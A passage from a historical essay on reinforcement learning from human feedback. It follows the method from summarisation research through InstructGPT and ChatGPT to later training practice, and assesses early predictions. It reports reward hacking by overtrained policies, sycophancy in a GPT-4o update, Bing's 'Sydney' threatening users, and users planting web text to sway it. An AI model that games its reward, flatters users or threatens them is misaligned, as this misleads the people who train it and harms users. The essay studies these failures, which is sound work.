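- **Method.** Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that they might otherwise have missed.
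- **Supervision.** Between 10% and 20% of a labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement. It answered questions in a chat room, held occasional video calls and dismissed the labellers who did worst.

The team paid labellers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed an obvious reason to rush. In a test on one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four and would agree half the time by chance. But in 2019 researchers had agreed with one another far more often than with labellers, and by 2020 that gap had disappeared.

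The second study also suggested that, for news articles, the earlier labellers had often been right to prefer copied sentences. Even the newly trained labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers looked through 143 such comparisons and examined the 20 in which labellers had most strongly favoured the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included something that was not in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights that news sites print beside a story, for readers who have already seen the headline. On Reddit posts, however, copied sentences did badly in the new evaluations, so the repair does seem to have corrected a real fault there.

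### A small model beats a large one

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used models similar to GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model with supervised learning to imitate the summaries in the dataset. The KL penalty then measured drift from this fine-tuned model rather than from the original one, with $\beta$ set to 0.05. InstructGPT later used the same three stages of supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

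Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger model trained on feedback did better still. Part of the improvement came from length, because the models had learned to write longer summaries and labellers liked them. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

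This was a much stronger result than the one from 2019, but the study did not compare RLHF with imitation of excellent summaries. The data took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and training the larger model by reinforcement learning took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor. For the same money, the team could have paid people to write excellent summaries and trained a model to imitate them. They acknowledged that this would have been the fair test but said it was too expensive. The study therefore shows that feedback improves on imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that it improves on imitation of very good ones.

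It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning added to the reward model. The team tried a simpler procedure in which the supervised model writes many summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. At the same average score, people judged these summaries to be about as good as those from reinforcement learning. The simpler procedure wastes computation on the summaries it discards, but it doesn't require further training of the supervised model.

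### When the score and the quality part company

The team also tested how far they could optimize a policy against the reward model before its scores stopped matching human preferences. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

The summaries improved with light training, but with more training their predicted quality kept rising while their actual quality fell. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model rated higher tended to be the ones that people liked less. The team published output from a policy for which the average logarithm of the change in probability had reached 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final models.

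The overtrained policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent were written in nearly the same style, with the same misspellings and three question marks in the middle. Each summary still gave a rough idea of the post.

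This is reward hacking again, and automatic scores did even worse. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test with ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level. On summaries from the model trained on feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance, agreeing with labellers only about half the time.

Even the final reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

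Anonymous reviewers for NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) reacted to *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) much as reviewers had in 2017. The overall assessment was that the paper had "little technical novelty" but strong results on a large scale, and would probably set a new standard for summarising. One reviewer was not sure that it would attract a broad enough audience at NeurIPS, as opposed to a conference on language processing.

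### Summaries of whole books

In September 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used the method to summarise novels, a task that labellers could not easily judge because checking a summary properly means reading the whole book, which takes many hours. Their system summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Labellers compared short texts at each step, so they could give useful feedback without having read the book.

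Most of the final summaries were clearly worse than human ones, though about 5% matched them. The project was the closest the team's published language work had come to the original plan, since AI systems were now helping people judge work they could not easily judge alone. By then some team members had also begun applying the summarising work to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

### Translation: ratings because they are cheap

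Researchers in machine translation arrived at a similar method while working on a different problem. A translation system normally learns from professional translations, which are expensive. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. Since about 2015, Artem Sokolov and others had been studying how a system could learn from a single score for each translation, without seeing a correct version.

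In July 2017, one month after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*. The phrase that later became the method's name was already in use outside the safety teams. The three researchers did not cite the earlier paper, and they gave the cost of translations as their motive.

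The feedback was simulated. A formula scored each translation by its similarity to a correct one, and the researchers then distorted the scores to resemble human ratings. To measure how much people's ratings vary, they studied existing ratings of 7,200 sentences. An individual could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100. The systems were trained with this feedback on about 165,000 sentences in each of two language pairs, German to English and Chinese to English. They improved with undistorted scores, and a realistic amount of distortion reduced the improvement by about 30%. The score served directly as the reward, so there was no reward model fitted to people's judgements.

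In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), two of them at Heidelberg University, replaced simulated feedback with feedback from real people. They too wanted feedback that was "fast and cheap to elicit from non-professionals". An earlier system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop had given to translated product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that those ratings were too unreliable, and tested whether more reliable ones would help.

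Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. The team fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons, then used each to train a translation system. The system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to a correct translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. These gains were modest, since training on correct translations could have added up to 7 points, but they came from very little data.

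This work is recognisably RLHF for language, with feedback from real people, a reward model and reinforcement learning, 16 months before Ziegler and colleagues published. But Kreutzer and colleagues drew on the safety teams' work, citing the 2017 paper and taking from it their method of learning a reward from comparisons. Their more successful reward model was fitted to ratings and did not need that method, and they also cited Knox and Stone.

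The Heidelberg study found that people agreed about as much when rating translations as when comparing them, and slightly more after a correction for harsh and lenient raters. Ziegler and colleagues, however, tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up because labellers' standards drifted as the model improved. Both findings may be right, since the Heidelberg students rated a fixed set of translations rather than the output of an improving model.

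### Summaries and dialogue

The closest parallel, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), appeared in the same month as the OpenAI work and had public research funding from Germany. The researchers wanted to replace ROUGE, which rewards summaries that people often dislike. They fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. People preferred its summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE.

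Ziegler and colleagues described the study by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent work that examined one dataset in more detail, and their own work as more general and larger in scale. They used 60,000 judgements per dataset, compared with 2,500 in the Böhm study, and a large language model for both the policy and the reward. The safety teams may have had some influence on Böhm and colleagues, who cited Kreutzer's study, which had drawn on the 2017 paper. Böhm and colleagues also cited APRIL, an earlier system that learned to summarise from users' preferences and shares its name with the Paris group's 2012 algorithm.

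Two dialogue projects from 2019 were less similar. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) described a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its user was. It turned its conversations into new training examples, and it could ask a user what it should have said instead. Low cost was again the attraction, because a chatbot in use could gather "a massive task-specific corpus at minimal cost". In the experiments, though, there were about as many new examples as original ones. The chatbot then learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so the project was as much an alternative to RLHF as a parallel to it.

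*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, July 2019) presented a method for learning from recorded conversations. The group, based at MIT, was mainly interested in a technical weakness of reinforcement learning, which works poorly if a system cannot try things out as it learns. They worked out several rewards from signs of a good conversation in recorded chats with people, so nobody had to compare answers. They then trained chatbots on each reward and tested them in live online conversations with people, where they did better than chatbots trained with earlier methods. OpenAI's summarising team named this paper as an earlier use of the KL penalty.

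### Would it have happened anyway?

The researchers on the five outside projects wanted cheaper data, better measures of quality or better learning algorithms, and none gave the dangers of advanced AI as their reason. This shows that researchers could see a use for human feedback in language systems without worrying about AI safety. By September 2019 at least one group outside the safety teams had combined real ratings, a reward model and reinforcement learning to produce text that people preferred.

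The parallels are weaker evidence about timing, because most of these projects took place after the 2017 paper became public in June of that year. Kreutzer and colleagues borrowed from it directly. The work of Nguyen and colleagues and the translation research that preceded it are the clearest case of independence, but neither used real ratings or a reward model fitted to them.

The groups also differed in what they were willing to pay for. People who valued feedback because it was cheap looked to the ratings that users give for free, but the failure with product titles showed that these could be too noisy to learn from. As late as November 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) raised the same worry and complained that few researchers had studied the problem. It also objected that no one had evaluated the reliability of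 the comparisons in OpenAI's work. This criticism seems too harsh, since both of OpenAI's papers reported how often labellers agreed, but it shows that some specialists outside the safety teams were not yet convinced.

Christiano had always expected good human judgement to be expensive, and his team was prepared to spend thousands of hours on it before there was a product to sell. This willingness was probably the safety researchers' most distinctive contribution to RLHF for language. They took most of their formulas from other people and added a large language model, tens of thousands of comparisons and a good deal of patience with labellers. The improvement between 2019 and 2020 suggests that the patience mattered.

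A large company could easily have afforded all this. The 2020 result also gave companies a commercial reason to try, since a model trained on feedback had beaten one ten times its size. Someone had to spend the money first to find that out, but ROUGE and BLEU already had well-known faults, and language models were improving quickly with or without human feedback. A delay of five years is therefore hard to believe. The work outside the safety teams is compatible with a delay of a few months to perhaps two years, and it cannot narrow the range much further.

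## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: how much the human feedback contributed

### From summaries to a paid service

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so customers had to phrase their requests very carefully. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Jan Leike explained that the model was predicting what would come next on a random web page.

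Christiano recalled in 2023 that the work on summaries had begun to seem ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe eventually led the effort to apply the method to the API, and a separate team formed for that work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over the original team.

The first version of the new models, which reached customers in January 2021, was trained only to imitate answers that labellers wrote. A year later InstructGPT became the default on the API, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. According to a footnote, the default models were trained with the same human feedback as those in the research paper but by a slightly different method, so the paper's results are only an approximate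 guide to what customers received.

The InstructGPT paper opens with everyday faults of language models but later gives longer-term reasons for the work. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They also wanted to show that a model can be aligned without becoming worse at other tasks, because developers of very capable systems might otherwise skip alignment. The project counts as safety-motivated because preventing harm from advanced AI was one of their stated reasons, though they conceded that they were not working directly on the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

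### Who wrote the prompts, and who judged the answers

The team chose its labellers with a screening test. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also had to write good answers to sensitive requests. Most of those who passed were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

It was harder to find suitable prompts. Customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers had to make up the first ones. Once the imitation-only version was available, customers began to send it instructions, and OpenAI trained on those. As a result, the three stages used quite different prompts:

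| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Nearly half of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing, such as a story. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were for ideas, and only 8% were chat.

To train the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, this repetition caused the reward model to begin memorising the data instead of learning what people liked. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation.

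Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the team said were what it really cared about. The team left the conflict between these aims for later work, so InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result could be harmful.

### What the win rates compare

For the main results, labellers compared two models' answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

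| InstructGPT model | Compared with | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | 85% |
| 175 billion | The same GPT-3 with a helpful prefix | 71% |
| 175 billion | Supervised model, 175 billion | 73% |
| 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | More than half |
| 1.3 billion | Supervised model, 175 billion | Somewhat less than half |

The fourth row shows the famous result that people preferred answers from a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3's own. But this was plain GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions. Against a supervised 175-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate good answers, the small model lost slightly more often than it won, though the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no exact figure. The two results are easy to confuse, partly because the graph plots every model's win rate against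 the supervised model. The 2020 study of summaries adds to the confusion, because there a small model trained on feedback did outdo a supervised model ten times its size.

The third row compares models of the same size, so it best isolates the effect of the later stages of RLHF. In that comparison, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model almost three times out of four.

Inconsistent judging limits how high these win rates could go. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each labeller independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, any two will agree at about that rate, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. By this rough estimate, a model whose answers were always better would still win only about 84% of comparisons. The 85% against GPT-3 would then mean better answers to nearly every prompt, and the 73% against the supervised model would mean better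 answers to more than four prompts in five. The real shares are probably lower, because people agree more readily when one answer is much better than the other.

The team also checked whether the test was unfair in other ways. Prompts written for InstructGPT might put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. To choose the helpful prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions best. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This reduces the worry, raised by the 2019 experiments, that a model had only learned to please the labellers who trained it, although the new labellers came from the same two contracting companies.

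### Truthfulness, toxicity and lost skills

InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness are less certain than the summary in the first version of the paper suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in that summary that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the body of the paper, they described the improvement as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. They thanked two of the test's creators, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gains. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only that InstructGPT gave such answers "more often".

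The improvement was clearer on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Yet in the paper's chart of these results, the models trained only by imitation made things up less often than InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT overall, but on this measure the reinforcement learning seems to have undone some of the benefit of imitation.

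InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the two models were about equally toxic. When researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. The supervised model was the least toxic of the three, but labellers liked its continuations least, perhaps because they were very short or garbled. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social stereotypes.

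RLHF also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could do, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term to the quantity that the policy maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log \pi(x)]$$

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty, with the supervised model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ as the starting point. In the new term, $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text. Giving that passage a high probability raises the objective, so the policy keeps training on its old task while it learns the new one. The weights were 0.02 for $\beta$ and 27.8 for $\gamma$.

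Adding the extra term worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, which lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost skills. With the extra term, InstructGPT even beat GPT-3 at choosing a sensible ending for a passage, but it still did worse on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

Some of InstructGPT's faults came directly from the feedback. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. The team suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model gave several theories. Few training prompts had contained a false premise, so the model had little training in rejecting one.

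### WebGPT and the making of ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from a different team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, led the reinforcement learning group that developed it, as Kara Manke reported for the University of California. Schulman had also co-invented the proximal policy optimisation algorithm that InstructGPT used.

On the way to a chatbot, the group built a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, described in *WebGPT* (2021). The project came partly from safety research. The paper's acknowledgements credit Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting it, and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual errors in language models. WebGPT learned from demonstrations and comparisons, but its best version did not use reinforcement learning. That version learned to imitate people's browsing. To answer a question, it wrote many answers and kept the one that the reward model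 scored highest.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said his team moved to chat for practical reasons: people usually want to ask follow-up questions, and a chat model can ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. He also said that he had turned his team towards language models only after GPT-3, because of what it could do. He did not give the dangers of advanced AI as a reason for either decision. The project's method and some of its questions came from safety researchers, but Schulman described it as an attempt to build a useful assistant.

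The new assistant used GPT-3.5, a stronger model than GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, using suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot, and the team ran several rounds of reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

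Schulman thought chat made the labellers' job easier. The older instruction had amounted to "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way", which was vague for both the model and the labeller. Most people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so both the labellers' judgements and the model's behaviour became more consistent. Labellers also rewarded things nobody had asked for. Leike told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged because labellers ranked it highly.

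Other laboratories were building similar assistants. Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Tom Brown from the 2017 project, had founded Anthropic in 2021. In April 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues cited this as concurrent work. In September DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on people's preferences and on their judgements of whether it had broken particular rules. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, co-wrote the Sparrow paper. People from the early safety teams were therefore working on RLHF assistants in at least three companies before ChatGPT came out.

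### A modest release

OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot in favour of tools for particular fields. It reversed the decision in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it". The company released ChatGPT on 30 November as a free research preview, and a million people signed up in five days.

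RLHF alone cannot explain this reception. Two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF. Developers could pay to use it through the API, but it attracted far less attention. The two models differed in their training data, but the larger differences were that ChatGPT was free for anyone to use and had a simple page for typing messages.

The people who built ChatGPT mostly described it in similar terms. Leike told Heaven that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT differed little from the earlier models on standard tests but was easier to use. He added that it "more readily infers intent" and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it.

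ChatGPT had better training for dialogue as well as a chat page. Liam Fedus, another member of the team, said that the conversational data had a large positive effect. Schulman told Patel that text-davinci-003 with a chat page would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, but that it was worse at recognising its own limitations and at getting facts right. The dialogue training therefore made a real difference to the product, but it is much less clear that it had to be reinforcement learning.

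A stronger base model helped too. Many people who tried ChatGPT had last heard of language models in 2020, if at all, so they were seeing more than two years of progress at once. Christiano gave this as one of the main reasons ChatGPT caused a sensation, along with the easy access and the training for conversation. He thought the public would soon have realized what language models could do anyway, probably with GPT-4.

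### What reinforcement learning added to imitation

Shortly after ChatGPT launched, Christiano argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had been trained only to imitate good dialogues. A critic replied that RLHF was more or less the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which overlooks GPT-3.5 and the dialogue data. The critic also made a better argument, that a company can more easily steer a model by judging its answers than by writing examples to cover everything it should avoid.

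The disagreement is hard to settle because several things usually changed at once. Even in the InstructGPT paper, the supervised model and the final model differed in their training data as well as in the use of reinforcement learning. Only about 1,400 of the supervised model's prompts came from customers, whereas the reward model learned from nearly 27,000 customer prompts, and the tests used customer prompts as well. The answers available for imitation were also short. When labellers answered their own prompts, half of their answers were no longer than 18 tokens, or about a dozen words. A supervised model trained on 30,000 careful answers to real requests would have been harder to beat. As with the summaries in 2020, the team did not compare RLHF with the best supervised model they could have trained for the same money.

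The extra training added less than 2% to the computing used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the supervised model took 4.9 and the final model 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations a second.) OpenAI concluded from figures like these that the extra training could teach the model little that was new and mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, imitation might unlock many of them too.

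#### Instruction tuning on academic tasks

The InstructGPT paper also tested a different kind of imitation, using FLAN and T0, two collections of academic datasets that researchers elsewhere had rewritten as instructions with correct answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate full-sized GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

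This result reflects the choice of examples more than reinforcement learning, because the team's own supervised model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, also beat both. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and factual questions, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

#### Two versions of the same model

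A more promising comparison is between text-davinci-003 and the earlier text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers written by people and model-written answers that people had rated most highly. The data company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, called text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback" model. It reportedly handled complex instructions better and wrote longer and better text.

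Christiano, who had seen some direct comparisons, called the improvement real but modest. But OpenAI warned in its documentation that different models might have been trained on different data, so some of the improvement may not have come from reinforcement learning. The comparison also leaves out much of what human feedback contributes, because text-davinci-002 had already benefited from human judgement. It was trained to imitate answers selected using people's ratings, though not to maximise a reward model's score.

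#### A thousand good examples

The strongest result for imitation came in May 2023. Chunting Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, and GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in its initial training and needs only a few examples to learn the style of an assistant.

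LIMA started from a different base model, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, so comparing it with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of RLHF either. The comparison is still good evidence that a useful assistant does not require reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because a few hundred test prompts reveal little about what a model will do once millions of people try to provoke it.

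#### Why imitation might fall short

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Suppose a labeller is asked to name a small town's mayor, knows the name, and writes it down. If the model has never come across that name, imitating the answer teaches it to give a name even when it doesn't know the right one. The same example would be good training for a model that did know the name. OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the labeller knows.

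Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. If the model invents a name and the rater notices, the answer earns a low score, and admitting ignorance may earn a higher one. But this works only if raters can spot the error, and OpenAI conceded that there was no source of truth during the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's summaries contained invented details, which suggests that raters often missed such errors or cared more about other qualities.

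Schulman's view, as he explained it to Patel, lies between the two sides. He thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but only by repeatedly letting the model write, having people edit the results and training on the edited versions, a process he said "looks a bit more like RL". He thought training once on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard for a model to match such answers exactly, even when they are excellent.

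From the evidence, it seems most plausible that people's judgements of the model's own output mattered a good deal, as did collecting them over several rounds. Reinforcement learning against a reward model seems to have been an effective way to use those judgements, but other methods would probably have produced a chatbot that most users found nearly as good.

### Bing's "Sydney"

A company can lose more from one alarming conversation than it gains from many slightly better ones, so average quality may be the wrong measure. People who think RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's success often point to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In some long conversations it called itself Sydney, threatened users, and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. People had by then spent months trying to make ChatGPT misbehave, with much less dramatic results.

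Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had rushed and trained the Bing chatbot by imitation alone. If they were right, RLHF might have determined whether a large company could sell such a product. But neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published how the chatbot was trained. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing ran on a next-generation OpenAI model that Microsoft had customised for search, and Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4.

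Even if the guess is correct, there are other explanations for the behaviour. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither used RLHF. This suggests the cause was poor training data rather than imitation as such. Bing also read web pages during conversations, so users posted text about Sydney online to influence it, which they could not do with ChatGPT.

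Schulman's recollections weaken the argument further. He told Patel that the first assistants OpenAI made from GPT-4, in 2022, used everything the company had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. He said they were often very good but sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". An early version of GPT-4 could therefore misbehave badly even after RLHF, so Sydney's behaviour is weak evidence that Microsoft had left it out.

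### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since found substitutes for both the human raters and the reward model. Anthropic introduced one of them, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. A language model compared two answers using written principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training a reward model for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without preferences, because a program can check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used only such automatic checks to train a model called R1-Zero to reason. It avoided a neural reward model because of the risk of reward hacking. But when DeepSeek turned the approach into a general assistant, R1, it used reward models in the final stage to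 judge helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no automatic check.

The large American laboratories also described mixtures of training methods. In May 2025 Anthropic listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for particular character traits among the methods behind its Claude 4 models. The same month, OpenAI said it fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by other models, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a recent update to GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic.

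Lambert's account of the leading models of 2026 fits this pattern. Much of the training that improves reasoning now uses automatic checks. Reward models trained on preferences remain useful for tone, clarity and judgement, where an answer can be better or worse without being right or wrong, but those preferences now often come from another AI system.

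## Which early predictions came true

Before 2018, safety researchers made claims about how useful human feedback would be and how it would go wrong. Most of these claims have since been reasonably tested. Below, claims that colleagues disputed get more credit than claims that most of the field already accepted.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody can write complex human goals in code, so machines must learn them | Mostly borne out |
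| Training on human judgements will be affordable | Borne out for work that people can judge in minutes |
| Feedback in natural language will be a big step forward | Partly borne out |
| Scaling up known methods may be enough for general AI | Looks increasingly right, but the forecast was cautious |
| Systems will exploit raters' mistakes | Borne out |
| People cannot train a system beyond what they can judge | Partly borne out |
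| Careless ratings will cause mild failures | Partly borne out |
| Long-term problems will first appear in weak systems | Borne out for some problems |

The first claim has mostly held for chatbots, which learn what counts as a good answer from examples and ratings. The main exception is tasks whose results a program can check, where developers have gone back to coded rewards. The claim took little foresight, because roboticists had given the same reason for using inverse reinforcement learning years earlier.

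### The price of human judgement

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had made human oversight cheap enough for practical use with the best reinforcement learning systems of the day. This claim about cost was riskier, since many researchers thought Christiano was wrong. It was true for Atari games, but The Register warned that harder tasks, such as sending emails, would need more feedback and could become expensive.

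Later models did need more human comparisons. OpenAI collected about 65,000 to train models that summarised Reddit posts. Meta collected over a million for a single family of chatbots, according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Leike and colleagues had expected that the number of comparisons would have to fall before the method could solve real-world problems, but it rose, and companies paid for them because the resulting products were worth the expense.

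Leike also told The Verge that the system would probably scale further, and suggested testing it next in more varied 3D environments (*This backflipping noodle has a lot to teach us about AI safety*, 2017). He was right that it would scale, but the most important extension was to text.

### A chatbot on paper

The most impressive early text, Christiano's undated essay *Efficient feedback*, is more a design than a forecast. Published on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, it considered how to train a system to answer questions. Christiano treated the central idea of the 2017 experiment as something still to be tried.

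The usual method was to collect questions with human answers and train the system to imitate the answers. Christiano saw several problems with this. It treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless. The system doesn't learn to admit ignorance instead of guessing, or to use mechanical language when that is its clearest way to explain something. Real users also respond to the system's mistakes, so their questions soon stop resembling the collected ones.

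He suggested having people score the system's answers and training a second system to predict the scores. The two systems would train in parallel, and the second would supply most of the feedback. He was unsure whether to use scores or comparisons but saw an advantage in comparisons, because the standard can rise as the system improves.

This is close to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and OpenAI made a similar argument about ignorance when it launched the chatbot. But Christiano did not predict that anyone would build such a system, and El Asri and colleagues had separately trained a small dialogue system on predicted user ratings by 2016. Christiano also suggested saving labour by asking people about the most informative cases, but in the Atari experiments this worked no better than choosing cases at random.

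### Feedback in words

In June 2017, Leike and colleagues wrote that letting people give feedback in natural language would be a "step-change". Amodei told The Register that language, or pointing at the good parts of the screen, would let a person communicate more in less time.

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so OpenAI could say that teaching the backflip took about 900 bits of feedback. A ranking of nine answers carries up to $\log_2(9!)$, or about 18 bits. A written criticism can carry much more, because the writer can identify the mistake and explain how to fix it.

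Later experiments gave this idea some support. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had a model revise its summaries in response to written criticism, then trained it on the best revisions. With only 100 pieces of human feedback, the model wrote summaries of roughly human quality. Constitutional AI also uses language, in the form of written principles.

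Even so, the people whose feedback trained InstructGPT and ChatGPT mostly ranked answers. Language turned out to be very important, but more because people were judging text than because they gave their feedback in words.

### Familiar methods, scaled up

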